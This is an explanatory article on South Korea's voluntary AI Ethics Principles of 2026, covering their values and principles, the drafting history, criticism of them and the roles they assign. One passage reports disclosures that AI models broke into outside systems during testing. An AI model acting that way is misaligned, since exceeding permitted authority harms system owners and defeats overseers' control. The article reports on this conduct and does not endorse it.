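# South Korea's voluntary AI ethics principles of August 2026

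## What did South Korea approve in August 2026?

In August 2026 the South Korean government approved the Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles, which set out how people and organisations should build, supply and use artificial intelligence. The principles carry no legal penalties. Science and technology ministers approved them at their 12th meeting, handling the item in writing rather than in person. Officials announced the decision on 24 August.

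The official text is *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), issued by the government of the Republic of Korea (대한민국 정부) with a cover date of 21 August. Reports differ on when the ministers acted. PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a long commentary on the website of Korean users of the PyTorch machine-learning software, dates the approval to 21 August. *정부, AI 산업·일상 확산 속도…자율주행 실증·윤리원칙 마련* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, dates the meeting to 24 August. Because the meeting was held in writing, with no single sitting, the ministers may have settled the text on Friday 21 August and the ministry may have released it on Monday 24 August.

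The text has two layers:

- **Three values:** human dignity, the common good of society, the sustainability of humanity.
- **Seven principles:** human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency.

The values are the document's overall aims. Human dignity means treating people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. The common good means that AI should build social trust and shared interests as well as improve individual lives. Sustainability means extending the benefits to future generations and considering the environment. The principles turn these aims into standards of conduct for the whole life of an AI system, from planning and data work to shutdown. Each principle has two or three sentences, 20 in all, and most of these are very general. Under human-centredness, for example, everyone involved should guard against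 excessive reliance on AI, both in designing it and in using it. An annex explains each sentence and lists roles for different groups, which brings the document to 23 pages.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) led the drafting with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy institute, and the two submitted the text to the ministers. The ministries concerned issued it jointly, so it is government policy rather than one ministry's guideline.

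The principles are addressed to "AI actors", meaning anyone with a part in an AI system's life cycle, including government, public bodies and civil society. The two main kinds are providers and users. A provider plans, builds, supplies or runs an AI system or a product containing one. A user receives such a system and uses it, or applies it in its work. PyTorchKR notes that a company that trains models or deploys services is a provider, while an organisation that uses ChatGPT or Claude for its own office work is a user. The same company can be both. The principles also define an "affected person" as someone whose safety, rights or opportunities an AI system touches, whether or not that person uses it. A job applicant whose documents an employer sorts with AI would be an affected person.

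### Ethics principles and the law

An ethics principle, like a law, states how people ought to act, but the state can enforce only the law. At a public debate on the draft on 14 August, Lee Jin-soo, an AI policy official at the Science Ministry, called law a "hard norm" and the ethics principles a "soft norm" (김, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야*). A soft norm carries no legal penalty, so a company that ignores the principles' sentence on excessive reliance would not be fined for it. A company that mishandles personal data may well break the law, but any penalty would come under a privacy statute, not the AI Ethics Principles.

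In the preamble to the AI Ethics Principles, the South Korean government describes them as a self-regulatory norm that has no binding force and does not replace legislation, and recommends that all members of society respect them. Under the same passage, ministries and sectors are to base their own ethics standards and guidelines on the principles. The principles could therefore shape the more detailed documents that a hospital or a bank may have to follow.

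They also rest on a statute. Article 27 of South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, provides for them. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, according to the US government's International Trade Administration, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Choi, Ko and colleagues, in *Global AI governance South Korea*, describe it as the world's second comprehensive AI law after the European Union's. (Some translators write "Framework Act", as in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*; it is the same law.)

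Much of the Act is about promoting the AI industry. In the English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), support for AI technology, training data, start-ups, data centres and the recruitment of specialists comes before the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. That chapter opens with Article 27, and binding duties on transparency and safety follow a few articles later. Penalties are in a separate chapter. The duties fall on businesses, and according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Act covers both those that develop and provide AI and those that offer products or services with AI in them. It has specific requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video modelled on its training data, and for high-impact AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The listed high-impact fields include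 the assessment of schoolchildren.

The AI Ethics Principles are not enforceable, but they apply more widely than the Act, which places enforceable duties on a limited set of companies. They cover, for example, a teacher who marks essays with a chatbot, a ministry that buys a screening system and a newspaper that reports on either.

South Korea already had a voluntary national text on AI ethics. On 23 December 2020, the Science Ministry and KISDI presented national AI ethics standards (the 2020 Standards) at a plenary session of a presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution". The ministry's press release (과기정통부, 2020) set out one supreme value, humanity, with three basic principles and ten requirements under it. The ministry called the standards a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than binding law, and wrote that they should not hold back research or put unfair burdens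 on companies. It also promised checklists for developers, suppliers and users. In 2026 the government has again promised checklists, this time by sector, along with an explanatory guide and teaching materials. The new principles carry out an article of a statute, whereas the 2020 Standards were not based on an AI law.

### The government's reasons

South Korea already had a binding law when it added the voluntary principles. According to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the Science Ministry, said at the August debate that society also needed a minimum standard everyone could agree on if it was to enjoy the benefits of AI and limit the side effects. Kim thought the process of debate mattered even more than the content.

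A more practical reason came up in May, when the ministry and KISDI published a first draft. Ministries and sectors had each been issuing their own guidelines, and Digital Today reported a concern that the relationship between them had become unclear and could confuse people. Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025) reports that the Ministry of the Interior and Safety had announced its own principles only months earlier. A common text above the others could help, but only if ministries revise their existing guidelines to match it, and the August document sets no deadline for that.

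Most of the official case, though, concerns how AI and its use have changed since 2020. Generative AI has become an everyday tool. Companies now also sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through a series of steps of their own, and "physical AI", which controls machines in the real world. Choi Woo-seok, the Science Ministry official who presented the draft in August, started from the premise that AI is now essential infrastructure and that using it is no longer optional, as Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) reports. That premise helps to explain why the new text contains so much for users. The 2020 Standards expressly did not assume an AI able to perceive, think and act for itself. The 2026 text does not assume a conscious machine either, but its drafters had to deal with software that acts on a person's behalf. The ministry spoke of a growing question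 about how much judgement to hand over to AI, according to 정 (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*.

In the preamble, the South Korean government sorts the resulting problems by scale. For individuals, it lists excessive reliance on AI and a weaker ability to make their own decisions. For society, it lists fair compensation for the data and creative works that developers use in training, changes in jobs, and false or manipulated information that threatens democratic decisions. For humanity, it lists the burden on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* adds more concrete disputes, including worker surveillance, plagiarism, and the use of AI in hiring and evaluating staff. The government's presentation slides also cited safety incidents that AI developers had disclosed earlier in the year.

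Excessive reliance on AI is partly a habit, so a public warning alone might help. A voluntary standard seems less likely to settle the question of compensation for creative works, which is a dispute over money between parties with opposed interests.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, presented the text as good for industry too. In a statement carried by Money Today, he said that speeding up AI innovation and creating a safe and trustworthy environment for AI were "not conflicting tasks". Choi Woo-seok had given a reason for such a claim ten days earlier, saying that the government must ease the public's worries about AI before the country can make good use of it. The ministers approved the principles together with a plan to commercialise self-driving technology and a strategy for technology start-ups.

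Bae's statement is plausible as a general tendency, but it is best read as a policy aim, because the two goals may still conflict in a particular case. The government's own text allows for this. The preamble states that values or principles may compete when people apply them. It sets no order of priority, and those involved are to look for a balance in the circumstances. Under the Annex, providers who explain an AI decision to the person it affects are also to consider trade secrets and intellectual property. A company may have good commercial reasons to explain less than that person would like.

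### Three lines of criticism

Some critics say the text is too weak. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, noted that "there are no sanctions for not following them" and said the main work would have to happen in sector-specific practice (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). An unnamed industry official told the same reporter that developers had to do most of these things anyway. Others in industry worry that a voluntary text may grow into regulation. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, feared that a sentence on telling the public or rights holders what material a model was trained on could influence legislation that was still under discussion. Civic groups object that the text says too little about rights. Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a watchdog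 group, wanted an approach based on human rights, under which people would learn when AI affects them, take part in decisions, and be able to object and obtain a remedy when it harms them.

The first complaint is milder than the headline suggests. Lee's article attributes it to "experts" but names only Choi, who did not ask for sanctions. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026), the version the newspaper published first, reports Choi's warning that treating the principles as overly prescriptive could reduce their practical value, because ethical questions differ so much between systems and industries. Choi then urged companies and industries to write concrete codes of their own.

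Industry's reaction was mixed. At the August debate, Kim Kyung-hoon said that companies had been waiting for a national standard and could use this one to review their internal rules. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI Software Industry Association asked for a detailed guide and an online advice service that small firms without ethics staff could follow. The academic and the trade association therefore both want practical guidance for particular services. There is sharper disagreement over commitments. Civic groups want affected people to have firmer claims against companies, while Kakao's representative wanted caution about at least one commitment already in the text. The complaints that the principles are weak and that they are creeping regulation can both be valid, since a text with no sanctions today can still supply the wording of a later law.

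Kim Kyung-hoon raised the objection to training data disclosure at the debate in Seoul on 14 August. He was responding to the draft, before the ministers had approved anything. The civic groups made their demands at the same debate. Choi Kyoung-jin and the unnamed industry official commented on the approved text, in reports published on 24 August.

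## How was the text written, and what changed along the way?

Two of the three values in the AI Ethics Principles, human dignity and the common good, come directly from the 2020 Standards, where they are basic principles under the supreme value of humanity. In the Standards, human dignity means that a person has a worth no machine can replace, and that AI must not harm anyone's life or health. The common good of society means the well-being of as many people as possible, including access to AI for groups that are often left out. The Standards' third basic principle is that technology should serve its purpose, which means that people should develop and use AI as a tool for human life, by ethical means.

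Ten requirements, including privacy, safety and transparency, put these principles into practice. Among the others, non-infringement rules out using AI to harm people, directly or indirectly. Publicness means using AI for shared benefit as well as personal happiness. Solidarity covers relations between social groups, consideration for future generations and international cooperation. Data management means using data only for its intended purpose and keeping bias in it low. The requirements take up 22 sentences in the 2020 Standards, compared with 20 for the seven principles of 2026. The new text is longer mostly because of its Annex, whose lists of roles have no counterpart in the 2020 Standards.

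Little of this was original even in 2020. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of AI governance in South Korea, describes the content as conventional and close to what governments and companies elsewhere had already published. It argues that the 2020 Standards stood out for openly aiming to help the AI industry grow, which it calls a "promote-first, regulate-later approach". The 2026 preamble has no equivalent of the 2020 pledge not to hold back research or burden companies unfairly. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary now that the AI Basic Act does so much to promote the industry. They did reassure companies by writing in the Annex that it should not be read as adding new duties.

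### From December 2025 to August 2026

The revision began in December 2025, according to Money Today. Asia Economy's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled* reports that until April the ministry and KISDI reviewed Korean and foreign cases and took advice from a panel of experts in AI technology, law, institutions and philosophy. A committee of nine discussed the direction and main issues, while a working group of eight wrote the draft. Digital Today reports seven meetings, along with written reviews.

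The panel's start date is less clear. Digital Today reported in March that the ministry had launched the panel on the 13th of that month, but wrote in May that it had been working since December. The March ceremony may have formalised work already under way. If the experts did begin in March, they held their seven meetings in about seven weeks.

At this stage the drafters also consulted industry separately to make the text easier to apply. The reports mention no similar consultation with civic groups before the first draft came out. In 2020, by contrast, the ministry spent three months gathering views from experts in universities, companies and civic groups, according to its press release.

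The ministry had planned a draft by mid-April and a final text by June, but missed both dates. It announced the first draft on 28 May and took comments through KISDI's AI ethics website from 29 May to 8 July. It presented a second draft at the public debate in Seoul on 14 August, and the approved text is dated 21 August.

최 reports that 116 written comments arrived between the first draft and the second, while Money Today gives a total of 153 opinions over the whole revision. Neither report explains the difference of 37, which might consist of remarks from the August debate, the earlier consultation with industry, or both. According to 김, the 116 came from industry, civil society, academia, government ministries and the general public. No report gives a number for each group, so it is unclear whether companies or civic groups submitted more.

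### The three versions compared

The second draft and the approved text have the same values and principles, so they share a column.

| | 2020 Standards | First draft, May 2026 | Second draft and approved text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall aims** | Humanity as the supreme value, with three basic principles: human dignity, common good of society, technology serving its purpose | Three values: human dignity, common good of society, trustworthiness of technology | Three values: human dignity, common good of society, sustainability of humanity |
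| **Standards of conduct** | Ten requirements: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, non-infringement, publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety, transparency | Six principles: human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, transparency | Seven principles: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency |

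The biggest cut came between 2020 and May 2026, when ten headings became six. Much of the content survives under other names. For instance, the approved text covers diversity under fairness and inclusiveness, and publicness under the common good. But human rights lost its own heading. In 2020 it came first among the ten requirements, with a sentence on the rights in international human rights law. In the approved text, human rights appear in the definition of human dignity and in a line of the preamble about international cooperation, but not in any of the 20 sentences under the principles. That helps explain why civic groups at the August debate still asked for a human rights-based approach.

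The addition of a separate accountability principle is the only change between May and August that a source attributes to the public comments. 최 reports that the ministry added it after considering the 116 submissions, but does not say who had asked for it. The 2020 Standards already had an accountability requirement, which the May draft did not keep as a heading. Under the 2020 requirement, designers, service providers and users had to be clear about who was responsible for what, to minimize harm. The 2026 principle keeps that idea and adds that when something goes wrong, AI actors should establish who is responsible and see that the people harmed get an effective remedy. It also adds that those with greater AI capabilities and resources should take on correspondingly greater responsibility.

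Sustainability moved the other way, from a principle to a value. This probably weakens it in practice, even though values rank above principles. The values describe what society should aim for, while the principles are the standards that AI actors are supposed to follow, and the Annex lists roles only for the principles. As a result, no provider, user or public body has a role that deals with electricity use, emissions or any other burden on the natural environment. The preamble and the sustainability value both mention the environment, but neither specifies what a data-centre operator should do about it. No source gives a reason for the move.

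Sustainability replaced the trustworthiness of technology, which in May had meant identifying and assessing risks and long-term effects in advance, and then managing them continuously. The drafters seem to have kept these ideas. The word for reliability in the approved text, 신뢰성, can also mean trustworthiness, and the reliability principle includes continuous checks on how a system performs. Preparing for risks comes under safety, and watching for long-term change is now part of the sustainability value. In effect, trustworthiness moved from a value to a principle, and sustainability from a principle to a value. This is more demanding for companies, because the reliability principle calls for actions such as setting a minimum level of performance and keeping a system within its permitted powers.

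The May draft had a safety principle but no separate one for reliability. Adding one makes sense, because a system can be harmless but unreliable, like a translation tool that garbles every tenth sentence. Events between the two drafts may also have played a part. According to PyTorchKR, the government's slides cited disclosures by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The disclosures were made on 21 and 30 July, after the comment period had closed. One sentence in the reliability principle, on keeping AI within its intended purpose and permitted authority, closely fits such cases. However, the government presented the incidents as background to the whole text, so the link to this sentence is a guess.

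The change from human autonomy to human-centredness is partly one of wording. The May draft already included respect for people's own choices under human dignity, and it remains there. But the new heading also covers how AI actors should define what an AI system is for, make it possible for people to intervene where necessary, and guard against excessive reliance. These are tasks for the people who design and run a system as well as for the person using it. A heading about autonomy would have suited guarding against excessive reliance, but it fits less easily with, say, an engineer deciding when a factory robot should stop. None of the reports attributes the new name to a comment.

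The new principles kept some features of the 2020 Standards, which also set no order of priority among their requirements and offered a general base on which particular sectors could build their own rules.

### The last week

MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026), a summary for subscribers to a regulatory news service, calls the 14 August text the "final draft", while 최 calls it the second. The ministry promised to take account of what people said at the debate, and Money Today reported that it would refine the text before publishing it later that month. The list of values and principles did not change afterwards. Press accounts of the draft give its headings and a few of its provisions, without the full wording, so any edits to individual sentences are harder to establish. Three requests from the debate offer a partial check:

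- **Inclusiveness.** Hong Yoon-hee, who chairs the non-profit organisation Muui, said that the Korean word for it could sound like a favour to minorities, and suggested another word or an explicit mention of accessibility, as 김 reports. The heading kept the original word. The approved text does have a sentence on equal access to AI, which the Annex labels "accessibility".
- **Training data disclosure.** Kakao's Kim Kyung-hoon objected to its place under transparency. In the approved text it is absent from the transparency principle's two sentences, but it remains in the Annex as a role for providers.
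- **Remedies.** Civic groups asked for stronger provisions on redress, and the approved accountability principle includes a sentence on it.

The outcome is weak evidence that the debate changed anything, even though the drafters seem to have accepted some requests and refused others. The sentences on access and remedies may already have been in the draft when the speakers asked for more. The drafters may also have placed training data disclosure in the Annex from the start. A published list of edits, with the reason for each, would show whether the debate changed the text.

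### Was the consultation long enough?

The public had much more time to respond in 2026 than in 2020. In 2020, the ministry published its draft on 27 November, held a hearing on 7 December and presented the finished standards on 23 December, 26 days after the draft. Asia Economy reported at the time that citizens could send comments by e-mail until 15 December. In 2026, 85 days passed between the first draft and the date on the approved text, and the period for written comments alone lasted 41 days. The drafters then had five weeks to work through the comments before they presented the second draft, and they changed the structure of the text in that time, so the first round was more than a formality.

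The end of the process was much more hurried than in 2020, when sixteen days passed between the hearing and adoption. In 2026, only seven days passed between the debate and approval. That left at most five working days, including the day of approval, to consider the speakers' points, revise the text and its Annex, and submit both to the ministers. The ministers decided in writing, so they had no meeting at which to discuss late objections.

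The timing matters more because the second draft was so different from the first. It had one new value and two principles that had not been headings in May, so anyone who commented by 8 July was responding to a different structure. A company that wanted to question the reliability principle, or an environmental group that disliked the new place of sustainability, had a week to do so. If the process matters more than the content, as Kim Kyung-man of the Science Ministry argued, the second draft deserved its own comment period, even a short one. The ministry was already two months behind its original schedule, and another two or three weeks would have done little harm because the text carries no penalties.

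One argument for the ministry's choice is that companies had been waiting for a national standard, and the explanatory guide and checklists, which many speakers cared about most, could not be finished until the text was settled. Another is that officials do not regard the wording as permanent. Lee Jin-soo of the ministry said at the debate that the principles should be revised as technology and society change, and the government promises in the preamble to review them regularly, though it sets no interval. The 2020 Standards came with a similar promise of continuous revision, but the government did not replace them for more than five years.

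## What do the principles ask of developers, users and the state?

The principles consist of 20 one-sentence statements. The Annex, which takes up 15 of the document's 23 pages, gives each statement a label, such as "controllability" or "over-reliance", and a paragraph of explanation. A table of roles follows, with a row each for providers, users, and "government and society".

These tables are the most specific part of the document. PyTorchKR counts 126 items in them, with 41 for providers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society. The official tables contain 127, because government and society have 50. The difference probably comes from an editing slip by the drafters, who listed nearly the same item twice under bias prevention. Both versions call for examining whether AI repeats or widens existing discrimination, and the second adds that academia and civil society should do the examining.

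### Who has which role

The South Korean government notes in its definitions that the roles can overlap. For example, a bank that builds a model to score loan applicants is a provider, and also a user when its staff work with the scores. The applicants are affected persons. If the bank bought the model from a software company instead, it might still be a provider, because the definition covers operating and managing a system as well as developing it.

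"AI actor" is the broadest term, and it is the subject of 19 of the 20 statements. The other statement is about actors with great influence. Taken literally, this means that a schoolchild who uses a chatbot is supposed to set minimum performance standards for AI, since the child is an AI actor too. The role tables specify who does what, and under them the child only has to understand that a chatbot can be wrong and use its answers accordingly.

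Affected persons have no row in the tables. They appear in other groups' rows, mainly as people whom providers should inform, consult or compensate. The users' row includes asking for an explanation when AI plays a part in a decision with a major effect on oneself. That role belongs to affected persons, though it would be odd to give them many tasks. For example, a job applicant whose documents an employer sorts with AI has good reason to ask for an explanation, but is not a user under the government's definition.

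The table below gives one role for each group under the five principles that deal with people's judgement, rights and access to information. The other 38 items fall under safety and reliability, which are more about how well a system works.

| Principle | Providers | Users | Government and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-centredness** | Give people a way to check, restrict or stop the system where necessary | Review AI output and consider other material where necessary | Teach people what AI can and cannot do |
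| **Privacy protection** | Consider at the design stage whether someone could use the system to track people | Avoid entering other people's private conversations, photos or locations in ways that violate their privacy | Scrutinise whether public bodies need the personal data their AI systems process |
| **Fairness and inclusiveness** | Check data, algorithms and outputs for bias, and reduce it | Avoid using AI to exclude people or spread hatred | Investigate discrimination by AI in fields such as welfare, finance and policing |
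| **Accountability** | Record the main decisions and changes | Take responsibility for one's own part instead of blaming the AI | Prevent public bodies from passing their responsibility to contractors |
| **Transparency** | Tell users and affected persons when AI plays a part in a decision | Mention the use of AI when sharing something made with it, depending on the context | Publish the purpose of public-sector AI systems and the agency in charge |

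### Human-centredness

AI actors should develop and use AI in ways that support people's judgement and strengthen their creativity. The main concern here is manipulation. The Annex warns against AI that exploits a person's anxiety or lack of information, or distorts the available options to push them towards a particular choice. Providers should not build such systems, and users should not use AI to manipulate others in this way.

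The statement on controllability calls for defining the AI's role and trying to let people intervene where necessary. The drafters do not expect a person to approve every step, because they accept that AI now does such broad and complex work that people can hardly supervise all of it. Instead, they describe limiting the system's role, monitoring how it runs, and restricting or stopping it when needed. This standard is realistic for an AI agent that answers thousands of customer emails a day, for example, since nobody could read each reply first. It also leaves much to the company's judgment, because the drafters do not specify when intervention becomes necessary. They say only that the right kind and degree of control depend on what the AI is for and how it affects people.

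The principles attribute over-reliance on AI partly to design. People may come to depend on AI because it was designed to take over too much of their judgement, or because the service makes its output hard to review. Providers should therefore look for features that encourage over-reliance and improve them. Users should recognise that AI may produce answers that reflect the user's own preferences. For example, a student who asks a chatbot whether an essay is good may get praise mainly because the student was hoping for it.

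### Privacy protection

Much of the privacy principle is ordinary data protection. AI actors should process personal data only as far as a specified purpose requires, with suitable safeguards. They should respect people's right to control their own data and help them exercise it. For instance, providers and organisations that use AI to process other people's data in their work should offer a way to correct or delete data.

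The statement on surveillance and other invasions of privacy also covers inference. AI can combine pieces of information to work out things about a person that no single piece reveals. For example, an employer might infer from an employee's calendar and messages that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. A rule covering only data collection would not prevent this, because the employer already has the calendar and messages. Under the Annex, providers should take measures to stop their systems from violating privacy by inferring what people have chosen not to disclose.

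Government and society should help people who find it hard to exercise their data rights because of age, disability, language or poor digital skills. They should also reconcile those rights with legitimate uses of data, such as research and journalism in the public interest. This is one of the few specific conflicts the principles identify, although they leave the solution to later standards and debate.

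### Fairness and inclusiveness

The three statements under this heading concern bias, access and participation, and AI actors need only "endeavour" to meet them. The drafters are cautious about bias because they consider it hard to remove completely and think that whether a bias leads to discrimination depends on the context.

The principles say bias can arise because training data reflects existing discrimination or contains too little about a particular group. A hiring tool trained on a firm's prejudiced decisions would repeat them, while speech recognition software trained on few elderly voices might transcribe older people's speech incorrectly. The principles ask providers to look for bias during development and, once the system is running, to keep checking whether the same people repeatedly get worse results.

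Under the principles, equal access means that nobody should face an unfair barrier because of their device, income, digital skills or the design of a product. It does not guarantee everyone the same outcome. Providers should ask people who may struggle with a product what they need, and try to act on the answers.

The participation statement is the boldest of the three because it refers to a right of all stakeholders to take part in discussions about the development and use of AI. The Annex narrows this to a chance to give an opinion and have it considered, and stakeholders need not take part directly in developing individual systems. Delivery riders, for example, could expect the platform that assigns their jobs to ask for their views and try to use them, but not to give them a place on the design team.

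### Accountability

Several organisations usually work on a single AI system. One may collect the data, another train the model and another sell the service, so when the service harms someone, each can blame the others. The principles add that responsibility is even harder to establish when a system acts partly on its own. They mainly call for a clear division of labour, in which providers settle who is allowed to make which decisions, keep records, and make sure that a company is responsible for every task.

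The principles acknowledge that tracing responsibility for harm may take several steps, but still call for victims to receive prompt and effective remedies. They ask providers to set up a procedure for victims to request help quickly. They ask users whose use of AI has harmed someone to report it and help establish the cause. But the principles do not specify who should pay while the companies are still arguing about fault, which is when a victim may most need the money. They also set no time limit and name no body to hear complaints.

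Under the principles, actors with more influence should carry more responsibility. For providers, influence includes data, staff and market power as well as technical capability, and those who have a lot of it should examine their effects on society more broadly. This also protects small firms, since the drafters explain that it does not place the same burden on everyone. However, the principles give no figures, so a company with two million customers cannot tell from the Annex how much more it should do than a start-up.

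### Transparency

AI actors should tell stakeholders in plain terms that they have used AI, to what extent, and what its limits are. The amount of detail can vary with the system's purpose and effects and the recipient's needs. Companies that supply parts of the same system should also share the information each needs to do its job. Providers also have a role in giving the sources of protected works, which is the item that Kakao's representative opposed.

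A separate statement covers trying to share and understand the criteria behind an AI's judgements and the level of risk. This matters most when AI helps to decide something about a person's rights, duties or opportunities. The greater the effect on the person, the more important it is that they can understand the reasons and, if necessary, object or ask for a review.

### The duties of users

The government deliberately addressed users. Money Today highlighted this in the headline of its report on the approval, which described users as "responsible parties" alongside developers. The Electronic Times (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper, likewise welcomed a norm for users and government as well as developers and suppliers in its editorial *AI윤리, 정의로운 활용 첫걸음이다*.

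The 2020 Standards were already meant for all members of society, including public bodies, companies and users, according to the ministry's 2020 press release. The 2026 principles add the list of 36 roles, which sets out for users in some detail what responsible use involves.

Some of the 36 roles protect other people: users should not defame anyone with AI, spread false information or create sexual images of someone without consent. Others are advice for the user's own good, such as not relying too heavily on AI. A few are really rights. For example, users should check how AI processes their personal data and have it corrected or deleted if necessary. It is odd to list this as a responsibility, since someone who never checks wrongs nobody.

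The roles also apply to very different users. A pensioner who asks a chatbot for a recipe is in the same row as an insurer whose staff use it to assess thousands of claims. Under the statement on greater responsibility, users should consider how the manner and scale of their use affect others. This helps a little, since it clearly gives the insurer more to do than the pensioner, but the Annex has no separate list for organisations.

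A more serious worry is that companies could use these duties as an excuse. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, its provider might reply that the patient should have checked the answer. The principles offer some protection against this by giving providers their own roles in preventing over-reliance and explaining a system's limits. But users can check only the information available to them. Under transparency, users should ask for more information about a product if they find it insufficient, but none of the four provider roles in the same table covers answering these requests. Providers have to set up a procedure for explanations only where AI contributes to a decision with a major effect on someone.

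### The duties of the state

Government and society have the longest list of roles, and those for the state's own use of AI are fairly concrete. The principles ask public bodies to publish what their AI systems are for and to set rules for human intervention when they use AI in important decisions. A citizen or journalist could check whether an agency had done these things.

Most of the other government roles involve creating support systems, developing standards or monitoring the effects of AI. The principles name no ministry and set no date for any of them, so it would be hard to show that the government had failed to fulfil them. Two of the roles involve revising laws, one to prevent surveillance and other invasions of privacy, the other to make explanations easier to understand.

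"Society" means the press, academia, civic groups and similar bodies. Their main job is to study the effects of AI and raise problems in public. The press and academics also have a role in reporting the risks of AI accurately, without exaggerating or downplaying them. Journalists may be wary of such advice from a government that is promoting the AI industry, although it covers downplaying risks as well as exaggerating them.

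### How firm is the wording?

Some of the 20 statements are worded more firmly than others. In eight, AI actors only "endeavour" (노력한다) to do something. The eight include all three statements on fairness and inclusiveness, two on reliability, and one each on human-centredness, accountability and transparency, but none on privacy or safety. Only one of the 20 uses "must" (해야 한다), a reliability statement on minimum performance. The other eleven are in the plain present tense, which reads as an instruction in a Korean document of this kind.

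The principles carry no penalties, so these differences have little direct effect. They could matter more when ministries and industries turn the statements into checklists, because a company can answer yes much more easily to "Did you try to prevent bias?" than to "Did you prevent it?"

Some of the choices about where to use "endeavour" make sense, since any company can decide not to spy on people but no developer can promise a system free of bias. Others are harder to explain. The statement on human intervention uses "endeavour", although designers can usually decide whether to include a way of stopping their system. The statement on remedies does not, even though an effective remedy may depend on courts and insurers as well as on the company.

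The Annex does not follow the same pattern either. Providers are to supply a means of intervention and take steps against bias, without the word "endeavour" in either case. The drafters wrote that the Annex adds no new duties, so the softer statement presumably prevails where the two differ. The choice of verbs may reflect the drafters' habits as much as any plan, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the principles.

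### When principles conflict: a refused loan

The principles have no order of priority, which matters when two of them conflict. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank lends only to people who score at least 600 points on a model it bought from a software company, and she scores 580. She asks the bank why it turned her down.

Under the principles, the bank should tell her that it used AI and explain the criteria and main grounds for its decision in a way she can understand, since a loan can have a major effect on her opportunities. She should be able to check the data it holds about her and correct any mistakes. The bank and the software company should already have tested the model for bias, including bias against women. If a fault in the model led the bank to refuse her the loan, she should have a way to seek a remedy.

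The bank could answer her in more or less detail. It could give her:

- the main reasons, such as a short time in her current job and two late credit card payments
- her score and the minimum score
- the weight of each factor in the model
- the records of similar applicants who received a loan

The Annex clearly supports giving her the main reasons. They reveal little about how the model works, and privacy is no reason to withhold them because the late payments are her own data. It is also clear that other applicants' records should be withheld, because sharing them would violate those applicants' privacy.

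It is harder to decide whether to disclose the score and the weights. With the weights, the applicant could check the calculation and perhaps show that the model had treated her unfairly. But the software company may regard them as a trade secret, and dishonest applicants could use them to manipulate their scores. Under the principles, providers should consider trade secrets, personal data and security, but the principles do not specify how much each should count, or whether a company may keep a trade secret when the applicant needs it to contest the decision.

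The bank could reduce the conflict by telling her that she would have qualified after six more months in her job, which reveals much less than the full set of weights. It could also publish approval rates for men and women without identifying anyone. Both measures would be compatible with the principles, but neither appears in them, so a bank would have to think of them itself.

It is also unclear who should decide. The people involved are supposed to find a balance together, but the bank and the software company have all the information and an interest in keeping it to themselves. The applicant cannot judge whether a secret deserves protection without knowing what it is, and the principles name no outsider to settle the matter. They say she should have the information she needs to request a review, but none of the roles they set out obliges the bank to carry one out. The closest is the users'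 role, which is to check AI results and intervene where necessary, but the bank is the model's user and would decide when intervention was necessary.

The Annex leaves government and society to set standards for the scope and method of explanations. Until they do so for lending, a bank could claim to follow the AI Ethics Principles whether it gives only the main reasons for a loan decision or also discloses the score and the weights.

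## What do they say about safety and reliability?

In the AI Ethics Principles, safety concerns harm to people's lives, health and property, and to society as a whole. Reliability concerns whether an AI system performs as intended in use. The two often overlap. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow is both unreliable and unsafe. But a system can also be reliable and unsafe. A program that writes convincing fake news reports on demand works as its maker intended, and it can do more harm as it gets better at the task.

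### Harm to people

AI actors should design and use AI so that it does not harm anyone's life, body, mental health or property. Examples in the Annex include a medical system whose error endangers a patient and a faulty machine controller that injures a worker. Another is AI that interacts with someone over time and keeps giving harmful or inappropriate answers, so the makers of companion chatbots should consider their customers' mental health.

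In the safety principle, "property damage" covers only losses that result from how a system operates. It expressly excludes infringements of intellectual property or trade secrets, so the dispute over training data falls outside the principle.

Providers should think about where and how people will actually use a system, identify the risks in advance and try to reduce them during design. If a warehouse robot will work among people, testing it only in an empty hall is not enough. Users should avoid endangering themselves or others with AI, and take particular care when health, safety or property is at stake.

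The principles say safeguards should match the risk, which depends on what the AI is for, where it is used and how serious the possible harm is. A recipe app needs fewer safeguards than software that sets the dose of an insulin pump. The principles do not specify who judges the risk, so in practice the provider will usually do it.

Providers should also prepare for foreseeable misuse and outside attacks. They should keep checking that a system's safeguards are hard to bypass, and design the system so that nobody can use it to degrade others, for example by making sexual images of them without consent. Users should report dangers they discover, and should not bypass or disable safeguards "arbitrarily" (임의로). That word seems to allow researchers to test a product's safeguards with the company's permission. It is less clear whether the principles would allow an independent researcher to do so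 without permission and then publish the weakness.

### Harm to society

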